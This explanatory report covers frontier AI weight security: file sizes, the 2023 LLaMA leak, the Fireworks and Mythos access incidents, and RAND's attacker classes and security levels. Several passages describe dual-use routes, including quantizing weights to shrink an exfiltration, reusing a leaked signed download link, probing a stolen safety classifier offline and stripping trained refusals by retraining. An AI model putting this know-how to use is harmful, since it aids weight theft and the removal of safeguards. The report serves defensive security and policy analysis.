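# Protecting frontier AI model weights: leak risk, access controls and what a regulator can check

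## Model weights and what a copy of them gives its holder

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A chatbot computes every answer by running the user's text through billions or trillions of these numbers. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly small amount of code can run the model on any computer that is large enough. Most frontier developers, those with the most capable models, sell access to their best models but keep the weights to themselves. A leak happens when weights reach people who were not meant to have them, by whatever route. In the best-known case, the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online in March 2023 after Meta had given them to approved researchers.

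### How training produces the numbers

A frontier AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections running from each layer to the next. A weight is the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then adjusts the same weights further, using selected examples and a system of rewards and penalties. A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests comes largely from post-training, so it is stored in the same file as the rest of what the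 model has learned.

Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, singled out the weights for protection because they are the product of the chips, data and research that money pays for. Someone with a copy avoids those costs and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout of layers into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

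### How large the file is

A bigger file takes longer to move and is harder to move unnoticed, so size matters for security. Working it out takes one multiplication: the number of parameters (the usual word for the learned numbers) times the bytes that each one occupies. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* makes a convenient example because it is an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers often store weights as 16-bit numbers, and 16 bits are two bytes, so a 16-bit copy would come to

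2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 trillion bytes, or 5.6 terabytes (TB).

Storing each number less precisely, which engineers call quantization, shrinks the file in proportion.

| Bits per parameter | Bytes per parameter | Size at 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 5.6 TB |
| 8 | 1 | 2.8 TB |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.4 TB |
| 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.9 TB |

Moonshot ships Kimi K3 at 4 bits per parameter. The file is slightly larger than the table's figure because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of numbers. Rounding can reduce accuracy, but Moonshot trained the model with the rounding already in place, which limits the loss. An outside version, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, compresses most of the network further, to 2.5 bits per parameter, so the model fits on a single server with eight Nvidia chips.

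Actual weight files tend to be somewhat larger than the simple estimate. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a model with a nominal 8 billion parameters at one byte each takes up about 10.4 billion bytes, probably because the name rounds the count down and some parts stay at higher precision. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running a heavily compressed model of roughly 750 billion parameters on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. Its weights take up about 360 gigabytes on disk, or less than 4 bits per parameter, compared with 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits.

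Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, but Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimated that the file for a leading model is several terabytes and called exfiltration "non-trivial but possible". RAND considered the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders, because large transfers are easier to spot. Quantization reduces that advantage. A thief who can run a program on a machine with access to 16-bit weights could round them to 4 bits before copying them out, which would leave a quarter as much data to transfer.

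### Where the copies are

A developer always has more than one copy of a model's weights. During training, the weights are spread across thousands of chips, and the training job periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which work can resume after a crash. A checkpoint usually holds more than the weights. For example, the system in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) also saves the optimizer state, the running record that the training algorithm uses to calculate its next adjustments. It splits the checkpoint across many files and stores with each piece its position in the full set, so that engineers can reload the model on a different number of chips. A thief would want all the pieces, which contain the information needed to reassemble them.

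After training, the weights are copied to the servers that answer users' questions, which must hold them in their chips' memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising weights in that memory, points out that these servers run on rented chips and in shared data centres in many locations. The weights also stay the same through millions of requests, which gives an attacker time. Some companies pay another firm to host their models. Outside evaluators may also hold a copy. Bengio and colleagues list full access for auditors before release as one way to catch dangerous flaws early.

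Access control consists of the rules and mechanisms that determine which people and programs may read, copy or run the weights. For example, a storage server may send the file to the company's chatbot service but refuse a request from an engineer's laptop. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, so a researcher who studies the model's answers can send it questions but cannot copy the file. RAND saw plenty of room to limit access in this way, since most uses of the weights do not require unrestricted read access to the full set.

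An insider is anyone with legitimate access: an employee, a contractor, a partner, or a software agent working for one of them. In January 2026, Linwei Ding, an insider at Google, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. Toner told the Senate that the case concerned large volumes of confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. Exfiltration means moving data out of a protected system without permission, for example when an engineer copies a weights file from company storage to a private cloud account.

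### What else an intruder would want

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists code and data alongside weights as parts of an AI system that need protection. Inference code loads the weights and runs the model. A thief without it would have to write a replacement, which is easy for a familiar architecture and slower for a new one. Training code matters more to a competitor, who could use it to build the next model.

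Unpublished methods are the hardest to guard. Toner describes these "algorithmic secrets" as often a few sentences long, sometimes one. Limits on file transfers would not stop something that short from leaking, and researchers carry these methods in their heads from one employer to the next. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information of this sort.

Training data, by contrast, is bulky, and suppliers hold much of it. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that produces training data for leading US developers. A rival could train on much of that material, and some information from the breach soon helped other people gain access to an Anthropic model.

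An intermediate checkpoint saved at the end of pre-training has most of the finished model's knowledge and little or none of its training to refuse. If the optimizer state comes with it, the holder can resume training where the developer stopped. An old checkpoint left in storage should therefore get nearly the same protection as the finished model, and arguably more attention, because fewer people are watching it.

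Many developers also run safety classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers and block harmful ones. Although a classifier is not a powerful model, an attacker who steals one can try thousands of phrasings on it until one gets through, without the developer seeing the attempts. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar worry about open-weight models, which attackers can study to find flaws in similar closed models.

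Passwords, access tokens and encryption keys, which security staff call "secrets", are valuable only because they give access to everything else. The most relevant breach of 2026, at the hosting company Fireworks AI, began with one set of misused credentials.

### Leak, theft, unauthorised use and distillation

Press reports use "leak", "theft" and "hack" loosely, and these words can refer to four quite different events. For each event, the useful question is what the outsider ends up with.

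Weights can leak without a break-in if the developer gives them to an approved recipient and a copy is then passed to an outsider, who has the complete file. By 2024, according to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked and could not be recovered. RAND cited press reports on LLaMA and on a model from the French company Mistral.

Theft gives the outsider the same file, or part of it, through a break-in or the abuse of a position inside the developer or a partner. RAND grades defences against theft in five security levels, according to the attackers each should stop. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights. A later breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, came close to being one. On 6 October 2026 the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials to get into customers'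 accounts. At first it detected no access to customers' models. A month later it said that for a limited set of accounts the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險*, 林 (2026) describes the affected models as incomplete model weights.

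In a separate incident on 24 October, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). It is unclear whether anyone obtained a working model. "Incomplete" could mean half-trained or missing pieces, and evidence that someone accessed a file does not show that they copied it. Still, a security failure at a company the customers had hired exposed their weights, and the customers' own access controls could have done little to prevent it.

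Unauthorised use of a model does not give the user a copy of its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it offered only to selected users. A small group from a private Discord channel was using it the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location using details about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of impact on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

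The group had access to the model, along with any answers it had saved. That is serious for a model with those abilities, and Fortune reported that the group was still using its access about two weeks later. But the developer can revoke access. Criminals also buy and sell this kind of access. 林 cites Google researchers who found that fraudulent use of other people's AI accounts can run up costs of $100,000 in a day.

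Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Companies do it legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six Chinese companies, including the maker of Kimi K3, had drawn billions of tokens from US models over millions of interactions, MeriTalk reported. An outsider who distills a model gets a new model with its own weights. Toner is firm that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, though it lets a competitor speed up or skip parts of the work. A White House memorandum from April 2026 similarly said that the copies fall short of the originals' full capabilities, but that whoever makes them can leave out the safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). How much distillation contributes to rival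 models is still in dispute.

### Why nobody can undo a leak

A weights file is ordinary data, and every copy works as well as the original. Once the file is public, the developer can ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to take it down. Bengio and colleagues think takedowns do some good because they deter casual users. However, takedowns do not reach copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. A search for exact duplicates would also miss altered copies, such as QuantTrio's compressed version of Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose files differ from the originals. Moonshot published its model on purpose, but the same compression tools would work on a leaked one.

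A leaked copy of the weights does not include the filters and classifiers that run on the developer's servers. It does include the refusals trained into the model, but the holder can remove these with further training on harmful examples, which takes far less data and computing power than building the model did. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, is a partial defence that survives a leak. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering held up against hostile retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. A developer has to choose this before pre-training begins, and it cannot help with a model sold for a skill that is also dangerous, such as finding security flaws in software.

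A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close an abusive account, fix a newly found flaw for every user at once, or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machine. Even well-meaning users may keep running an old version, since no one can make them install an update. Bengio and colleagues add that someone who holds stolen weights lacks the legal and commercial reasons a company has to be careful.

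A leaked model's lead over other models fades with time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so much of what a leaked model can do will probably be available for free within a year or so. That reduces the commercial loss, but it is less reassuring when the concern is a dangerous ability, because the harm could come in the months before anyone else has it.

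## How Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and about a week later anyone could download it. The weights got out through the process Meta had set up to give them to researchers, with no reported break-in, so this was a leak rather than a theft. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described it as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

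### How researchers got the weights

LLaMA was a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. All four were base models, not chatbots. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented them as a way for researchers without much computing power to study language models. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on many benchmarks. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* explained that this smaller model ran on a single data-centre chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour.

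Meta put the code for running LLaMA on GitHub, a public site where programmers share software, so outsiders lacked only the weights. Academics and people in government, civil society and industry research laboratories could apply for them, and Meta decided case by case. The licence allowed only noncommercial research, a restriction Meta said was meant to "prevent misuse".

The instructions in Meta's *LLaMA*, the project's GitHub page, describe the procedure:

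1. The applicant filled in a Google form.
2. If Meta approved the request, it emailed the applicant a signed URL, a web address with a code attached.
3. The applicant pasted the address into a short download script and ran it. Meta's server checked the code and sent the files.

The third step is the weak point. The server checks that the code in a signed URL is valid but does not check who is using it, so anyone with the URL can download the files, not just the researcher it was meant for.

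### The torrent and the pull requests

The leak began on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Verge dates the post to Friday, 3 March, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also gives Friday. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post at about 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time. That was Thursday morning in the United States, so time zones do not explain the difference.

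A user named "llamanon" posted a torrent in a discussion thread about chatbots. A torrent lets people download a large file in pieces from one another's computers. No central server holds the file, so a company has no single operator to complain to. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with the official release and that they matched.

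Someone then submitted a pull request, or proposed change, to add the torrent to the download instructions on Meta's GitHub page. Anyone can submit or read pull requests on a public project. The submitter offered to "save bandwidth" and put the torrent next to the link to Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at having to apply. A second pull request pointed to another set of the weights. People also uploaded copies to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

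### Presser's account of the download link

The most detailed account of that weekend comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn (2023) and published the full text of his interview with The Verge. Presser was downloading the torrent, which he expected to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he found a working download link in one of the files that had already arrived, and he took it to be the one Meta had sent to the leaker. The link downloaded the weights directly from Meta's server, at 220 megabytes per second by his account, and he told everyone about it.

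Presser said Meta shut the link off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying all the files to a Cloudflare storage service. Most cloud providers charge for every gigabyte that leaves their servers, which makes it expensive to give a large model away, but Cloudflare's service did not. Presser changed his download script to use the new copy, and his announcement drew more than 140,000 views.

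His figures for the download speed are slightly inconsistent. *llama-dl* (2023), the GitHub page where he shared the script that night, gives an average of around 120 megabytes per second, with 220 only in bursts. The same page shows a timed run that fetched all four models in 19 minutes and 21 seconds. A later version gives the total size as 235 gigabytes, which matches the previous section's estimate for about 117 billion parameters at two bytes each. Downloading that much in 19 minutes requires an average of about 200 megabytes per second, while at 120 it would have taken 33 minutes. At either speed, a stranger could have downloaded the whole family of models from Meta's server in roughly half an hour.

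Some of this account can be checked independently. GitHub's records show that the llama-dl page existed and that Meta objected to it. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files, but it does not say how it knew. Presser pointed a torrent program at the files he had downloaded through the link, and the program accepted them as complete. Torrent programs do this only when the data match, which would mean the torrent and the link supplied identical files.

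The rest depends on Presser's word: where he found the link, how fast it was, when it stopped working and that Meta disabled it. He inferred the last point. The link could have expired by itself, as signed URLs often do, or been cut off automatically after heavy use, as happens on some services. But it stopped working soon after he publicised it, in the middle of the night on a weekend, so it seems likelier that someone at Meta noticed. Presser also assumed that thousands of people downloaded the model from his copy, but he gave no count.

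### Which controls existed and which failed

| Control | Did Meta have it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Yes | At least one approved person's copy or link got out |
| Licence | Yes | It did not stop the leaker |
| Link tied to a person | Probably | The link worked for strangers too |
| Download limits | No sign of any | The full set could leave in about half an hour |
| Monitoring | Unclear | The link apparently worked until Presser publicised it |
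| Revocation | For the link only | It came after the torrent had spread |
| Tracing | Probably, through the link | Meta published no result |

Meta's announcement lists the kinds of people who could apply for access. Neither the announcement nor the download instructions describe how Meta verified applicants' identities or checked how they would store the files. In June 2023, two US senators wrote that the vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal" (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023). Stricter checks would probably have lowered the risk, but a single misjudged recipient could still have leaked the model.

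A licence deters people who expect the owner to find them and sue. Someone posting anonymously on 4chan may not expect either. The people who downloaded the torrent had not agreed to Meta's terms, so Meta had to rely on copyright when it tried to get copies taken down.

Presser thought that Meta generated a separate link for each approved applicant. Separate links help identify afterwards whose link leaked, but they don't stop others from using it unless the server also requires a login or accepts requests only from the researcher's institution. If Presser's account is right, Meta's server did neither.

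**Download limits.** Disabling each link after one complete download would not have prevented the leak, because an approved researcher needs to download the complete file once and could make a torrent from that copy. It would, however, have made the link useless to Presser and his readers. A speed limit would only have delayed the leak.

**Monitoring.** According to Presser, the link still worked while it sat in a public torrent, probably for more than a day. Requests for the same files from many unrelated addresses should have been easy to spot. Either nobody at Meta was looking for that pattern, or too few people had found the link to create it. Analytics India Magazine saw no sign that Meta acted against the torrent in the first few days.

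Closing the link cut off one source of copies, but by then there were others. Meta could not disable weights it had already handed over.

Tracing the leak may have worked by luck. A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that differs for each recipient, so the owner can tell which copy a leaked file came from. LLaMA does not seem to have had one, because the torrent matched the files that Di Ferrante received from Meta, and watermarked copies would differ under an exact comparison. The best clue was a link that the leaker apparently forgot to remove. Without it, Meta would have had only its list of approved applicants.

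Most of these controls deal with how the file reaches the recipient, but LLaMA leaked after recipients had received it. Apart from choosing recipients better, the surest fix is to let researchers work with a model without giving them the file, an approach discussed in the section on access controls.

### Was the leaker ever identified?

Whoever leaked LLaMA is publicly known only by the pseudonym "llamanon". Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from, and a spokesperson told Vice only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

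Meta may know more than it has published. Presser said he would be shocked if the company had not compared the link in the torrent with its list of issued links. A match would identify the person Meta sent the link to, who may not have posted the files. A colleague could have forwarded the email, or someone could have read the recipient's inbox. Presser doubted that the leaker was a Meta employee, since the company was sending links to outside researchers anyway.

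### Meta's takedown notices

On 6 March, Meta first asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights, and the site complied. In one case, osanseviero posted a public notice of the request, *Legal issue(s)*, on behalf of Hugging Face and asked both Meta and the uploader to comment publicly. Vice reported that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights.

Two weeks later, on 20 March, a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about Presser's llama-dl repository, or project folder. Other users had made copies of it, known as forks. According to GitHub's published record of Meta's notice (2023), the firm wrote that it had reviewed a representative number of the forks and believed that all or most infringed as much as the original. Because the whole group numbered more than a hundred, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories.

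The removals had less effect than the figure of 403 suggests. Presser's repository held a page of text and a short script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, so removing it and its forks did not affect the torrent.

GitHub later restored the script. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report, says the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site then restores the content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. Meta does not appear to have taken further legal action. To keep the script offline, it would have had to argue in court that model weights can be copyrighted.

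Otherwise Meta changed little. It told Vice that its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness, and *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company would not stop its open research practices. On 18 July 2023, about four and a half months after the torrent, Meta went further and released Llama 2, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, with weights that people could download and use for many commercial purposes. It is unclear whether the leak influenced this decision, but from then on anyone who wanted a Meta model of this kind could legally get a better one than the leaked LLaMA.

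### What people built with it

The first users were disappointed. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which made the model repeat itself. After changing them, he judged the results close to GPT-3's. His fix was a small example of the help Meta had hoped to get from outside researchers.

People quickly got the model running on cheaper hardware. Stella Biderman, who directs the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the main constraint, because most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. By then one user had rounded that version's weights to 8 bits each and was running it on a single rented chip for about $1.50 an hour. Others had the smallest version working on a consumer graphics card, and on an ordinary desktop processor at several words a second. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program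 for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. Justine Tunney (2023), who contributed to the program, thought it drew so much attention because it lowered the barriers to running large models. Llama.cpp is still in active development in late 2026, and many tools for running models at home are built around it.

Researchers at Stanford created Alpaca by training the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA to follow instructions, at modest cost. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they held back Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta. It notes the irony that careful researchers were respecting Meta's terms when people with worse intentions could use the leaked copy.

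It is unclear how much of this activity the leak caused, because some of the best-known projects came from people who had, or could have had, approved access. But the leak clearly brought in many hobbyists who would never have applied for access or whom Meta would have turned down.

### Which of the predicted harms were documented

After the leak, security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". CyberScoop called disinformation "eminently possible" and said that, with more training, the model could help with malware or explosives.

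The best-documented harm from the leak is hateful and violent content, produced on a relatively small scale. Siegel's *‘RedPilled AI’* (2023) describes how 4chan users shared setup guides for the leaked model and within two weeks had it producing antisemitic conspiracy theories. They also made chatbots that caricatured a Black woman and a young left-wing activist, and others that wrote scenes of extreme violence. Siegel feared that such bots would draw people further into extremism.

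Siegel's evidence is mostly screenshots and forum posts. These show that people made the bots, but not how many others used them or whether anyone's views changed. Not every bot depended on the leak. Some ran on Character.AI, a public chatbot service, and the maker of BasedGPT, a LLaMA bot that users prompted into hate speech, told DeepLearning.AI that he had downloaded the model legitimately. Siegel also writes that users got around LLaMA's safety features. This probably overstates the obstacle, because LLaMA was only a base model.

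No one seems to have publicly traced any spam, phishing or disinformation to the leaked weights. This is only weak evidence that they weren't used for these purposes, because a phishing email does not reveal which model wrote it, and a criminal running LLaMA at home leaves no logs with Meta. In a later and more serious case, Nover reported in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the military, had built a model for military use on one of Meta's Llama models. Nover attributes this to Meta's policy of openness, and nothing connects it to the 2023 leak.

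### A security failure or a foreseeable release

Critics saw the leak as a failure of Meta's access restrictions. Meta had said the restrictions were meant to prevent misuse, and they held for about a week. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who went looking for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each new model that circulated widely gave someone another chance to discover a dangerous ability. Biderman told The Verge that if people ignore the terms on which a company shares its work, companies will share less.

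The other view is that Meta had in effect published the model already. It was sending complete copies to people around the world who had only filled in a web form, and it had announced that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, so it should have expected the file to spread. People who held this view also thought the spread did more good than harm. Di Ferrante said that open models keep a few companies from monopolising the technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted that slightly weaker models had been freely available for years without the predicted wave of misuse. They wrote only ten days after LLaMA's announcement, which was too early to judge LLaMA itself, but their point about the earlier models was sound.

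On balance, the leak's consequences so far support the optimists. The documented harms are real but limited, the tools built around LLaMA are still widely used, and Meta soon released a stronger model for free. In April 2023, the company Together AI was already rebuilding LLaMA's training data from public sources so that others could train an open equivalent, which suggests that secrecy would not have lasted long anyway.

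The leak did little damage mainly because LLaMA was only about as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020. Meta's access controls played no part in limiting the damage, and they would have worked no better for a more dangerous model. If Meta had used the same form and emailed link to send out a model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, one careless or malicious recipient could have put it on 4chan just as quickly.

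## Attackers, routes of attack and security levels

Whoever leaked LLaMA needed no hacking skill, because Meta was already sending out the weights. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers faces a wider range of attackers, from hobbyists to intelligence agencies, and defences that stop a hobbyist may barely slow an agency. Most discussion of the problem now uses the framework in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The report lists 38 routes to a model's weights, sorts attackers into five classes, estimates each class's chance of success by each route, and defines five security levels to match the attacker classes.

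### Five classes of attacker

RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and existing access they can put into one operation. The last column of the table shows the number of attack routes, out of 38, on which RAND gave each class of attacker at least a 60% chance of success.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Routes at 60% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
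| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days | $1,000 | 0 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | 2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | 13 |
| OC4 | Leading cyber powers, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | 18 |
| OC5 | Leading cyber powers, top priorities | 1,000 specialists, years | $1 billion | 29 |

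Unlike OC2 attackers, OC3 attackers can bribe staff, compromise suppliers and find zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. OC5 attackers, unlike those at OC4, can plant employees, get past physical access controls and reach computers that aren't connected to the internet. RAND thought the top cyber powers could each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

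OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders such as senior researchers. An insider has much less money and hacking expertise than a syndicate, but starts with access that the syndicate would have to work for. RAND put them in one class because defending against either takes about the same investment, even though the measures differ.

### The 38 routes

RAND calls the routes attack vectors and groups them into nine categories. The table gives one example from each, with RAND's scores for three of the five classes. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%.

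| Category (number of routes) | Example | OC1 | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Using a known flaw in software that the target has not updated | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Using a bug in the login software itself | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Finding a second, less protected copy | 2 | 3 | 5 |
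| AI-specific attacks (5) | Tampering with machine-learning software that the developer uses | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Working out data from a machine's electromagnetic emissions | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Physical access (7) | Planting a malicious device in the building | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Going through a vendor that holds information | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing an employee | 1 | 4 | 5 |

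A real theft would usually combine several of these categories of attack. One of RAND's cases, the breach at the password manager LastPass, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. The Fireworks AI intruder used the company's own credentials, and the group that reached Claude Mythos Preview used details stolen from a vendor. Because the categories are so different, strength in one does not make up for weakness in another, and a company with flawless software can still hire a spy.

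RAND includes distillation among the AI-specific attacks because its report covers imitating a model as well as copying the weight file. The LLaMA leak is harder to place, but the closest match is probably "organizationally approved access", the last route on the list. RAND gives amateurs a score of 1 on this route and OC5 attackers a 5. The amateurs' score makes sense for a company that approves few outsiders, but it would have been far too low for Meta in 2023, when people could apply for access through a web form.

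### Where the scores come from

RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six government security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. RAND listed a route of attack if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the route new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The experts then scored the routes over several rounds and debated them at workshops.

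Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain. A low score can still mean a high overall risk if many people try. If ten independent groups each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The scores are also rough. Most experts commented on a minority of the routes, some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion. The report is also inconsistent about how many routes are out of reach for everyone except states. Its summary gives about a dozen, its main text eight, and its table of scores nine.

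The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about what states can do and about routes that few people outside intelligence agencies have seen used, such as reading data from a machine's emissions. RAND thought the scores were more likely to be too low than too high. States' best operations often stay secret for years, and an agency that already owns a hacking tool pays little to use it again.

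### The five security levels

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes a system that should stop one class of attacker. A developer at any level should also have all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Representative measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multi-factor login; least privilege; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
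| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme; attack tests by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations (OC4) | A hardware limit on outgoing data; chips that keep the weights hidden while in use; a ban on personal devices nearby |
| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations (OC5) | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; hardware and software only from in-house teams or extremely reliable suppliers |

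RAND generally put a measure in the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20% chance of succeeding by the route the measure blocks, then adjusted the lists with the experts. The higher levels also call for independent layers of defence (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), so that an attacker who breaks one still has to get through the others.

SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. RAND defined SL1 to SL4 as levels that can "likely" stop their attackers, but SL5 only as a level for which someone could plausibly claim this.

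The experts agreed on most of SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the rest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop all attackers, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some thought extremely useful and cheap and others thought useless and disruptive. Because the experts disagreed so widely, the lists for SL4 and SL5 are best read as informed proposals.

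### What could be done in a year

Nevo and colleagues picked out urgent steps that frontier developers had not fully taken in 2024, and thought most of them feasible within about a year:

- gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems
- give fewer people access, and make the software through which they use the weights harder to copy from
- set up an insider-threat programme
- add backup layers of defence
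- pay outside specialists to attack the system as a real adversary would, which security staff call a red-team test.

They also recommended confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights while a chip is working with them. They expected this to take more effort than the other steps, but it was one of the few advanced measures the experts overwhelmingly supported.

Stopping the strongest states would take much longer, perhaps five years. It would require physical limits on the data leaving any network that holds weights, isolated networks for training and research, and a new kind of secure device that can run a model without releasing its weights. In 2024 RAND thought no one could protect an internet-connected model from these attackers. It advised developers to start work early because they might not start without prompting.

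### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started to turn RAND's top level, SL5, into a specification in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

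Version 0.1, dated March 2026, contains 43 controls. Each adds to an entry in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. The draft covers only what developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and specialised staff. Its main requirements are:

- The network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the weights, each in a single building, and run only code that the developer has tested and signed.
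- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers travel on encrypted physical media.
- Buildings follow US intelligence standards for rooms that hold secret material, including shielding against emissions.
- Staff go through one of five grades of vetting. Sensitive operations on the weights need two people, and so does entry to secure areas.
- AI chips keep the weights hidden from the computer they are plugged into and can prove what software they are running. Current commercial chips fall short of this.
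- Data from outside waits in a separate area while the developer screens it for material meant to corrupt a model.

Customers could not use a model kept under these rules, because no part of the network is open to the public. The draft therefore offers little help to a company that wants to sell access to a model and also protect it from the strongest states. Its main use case is a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model would earn more by doing research in-house than by serving customers. RAND's version of SL5 made an exception for models in commercial use.

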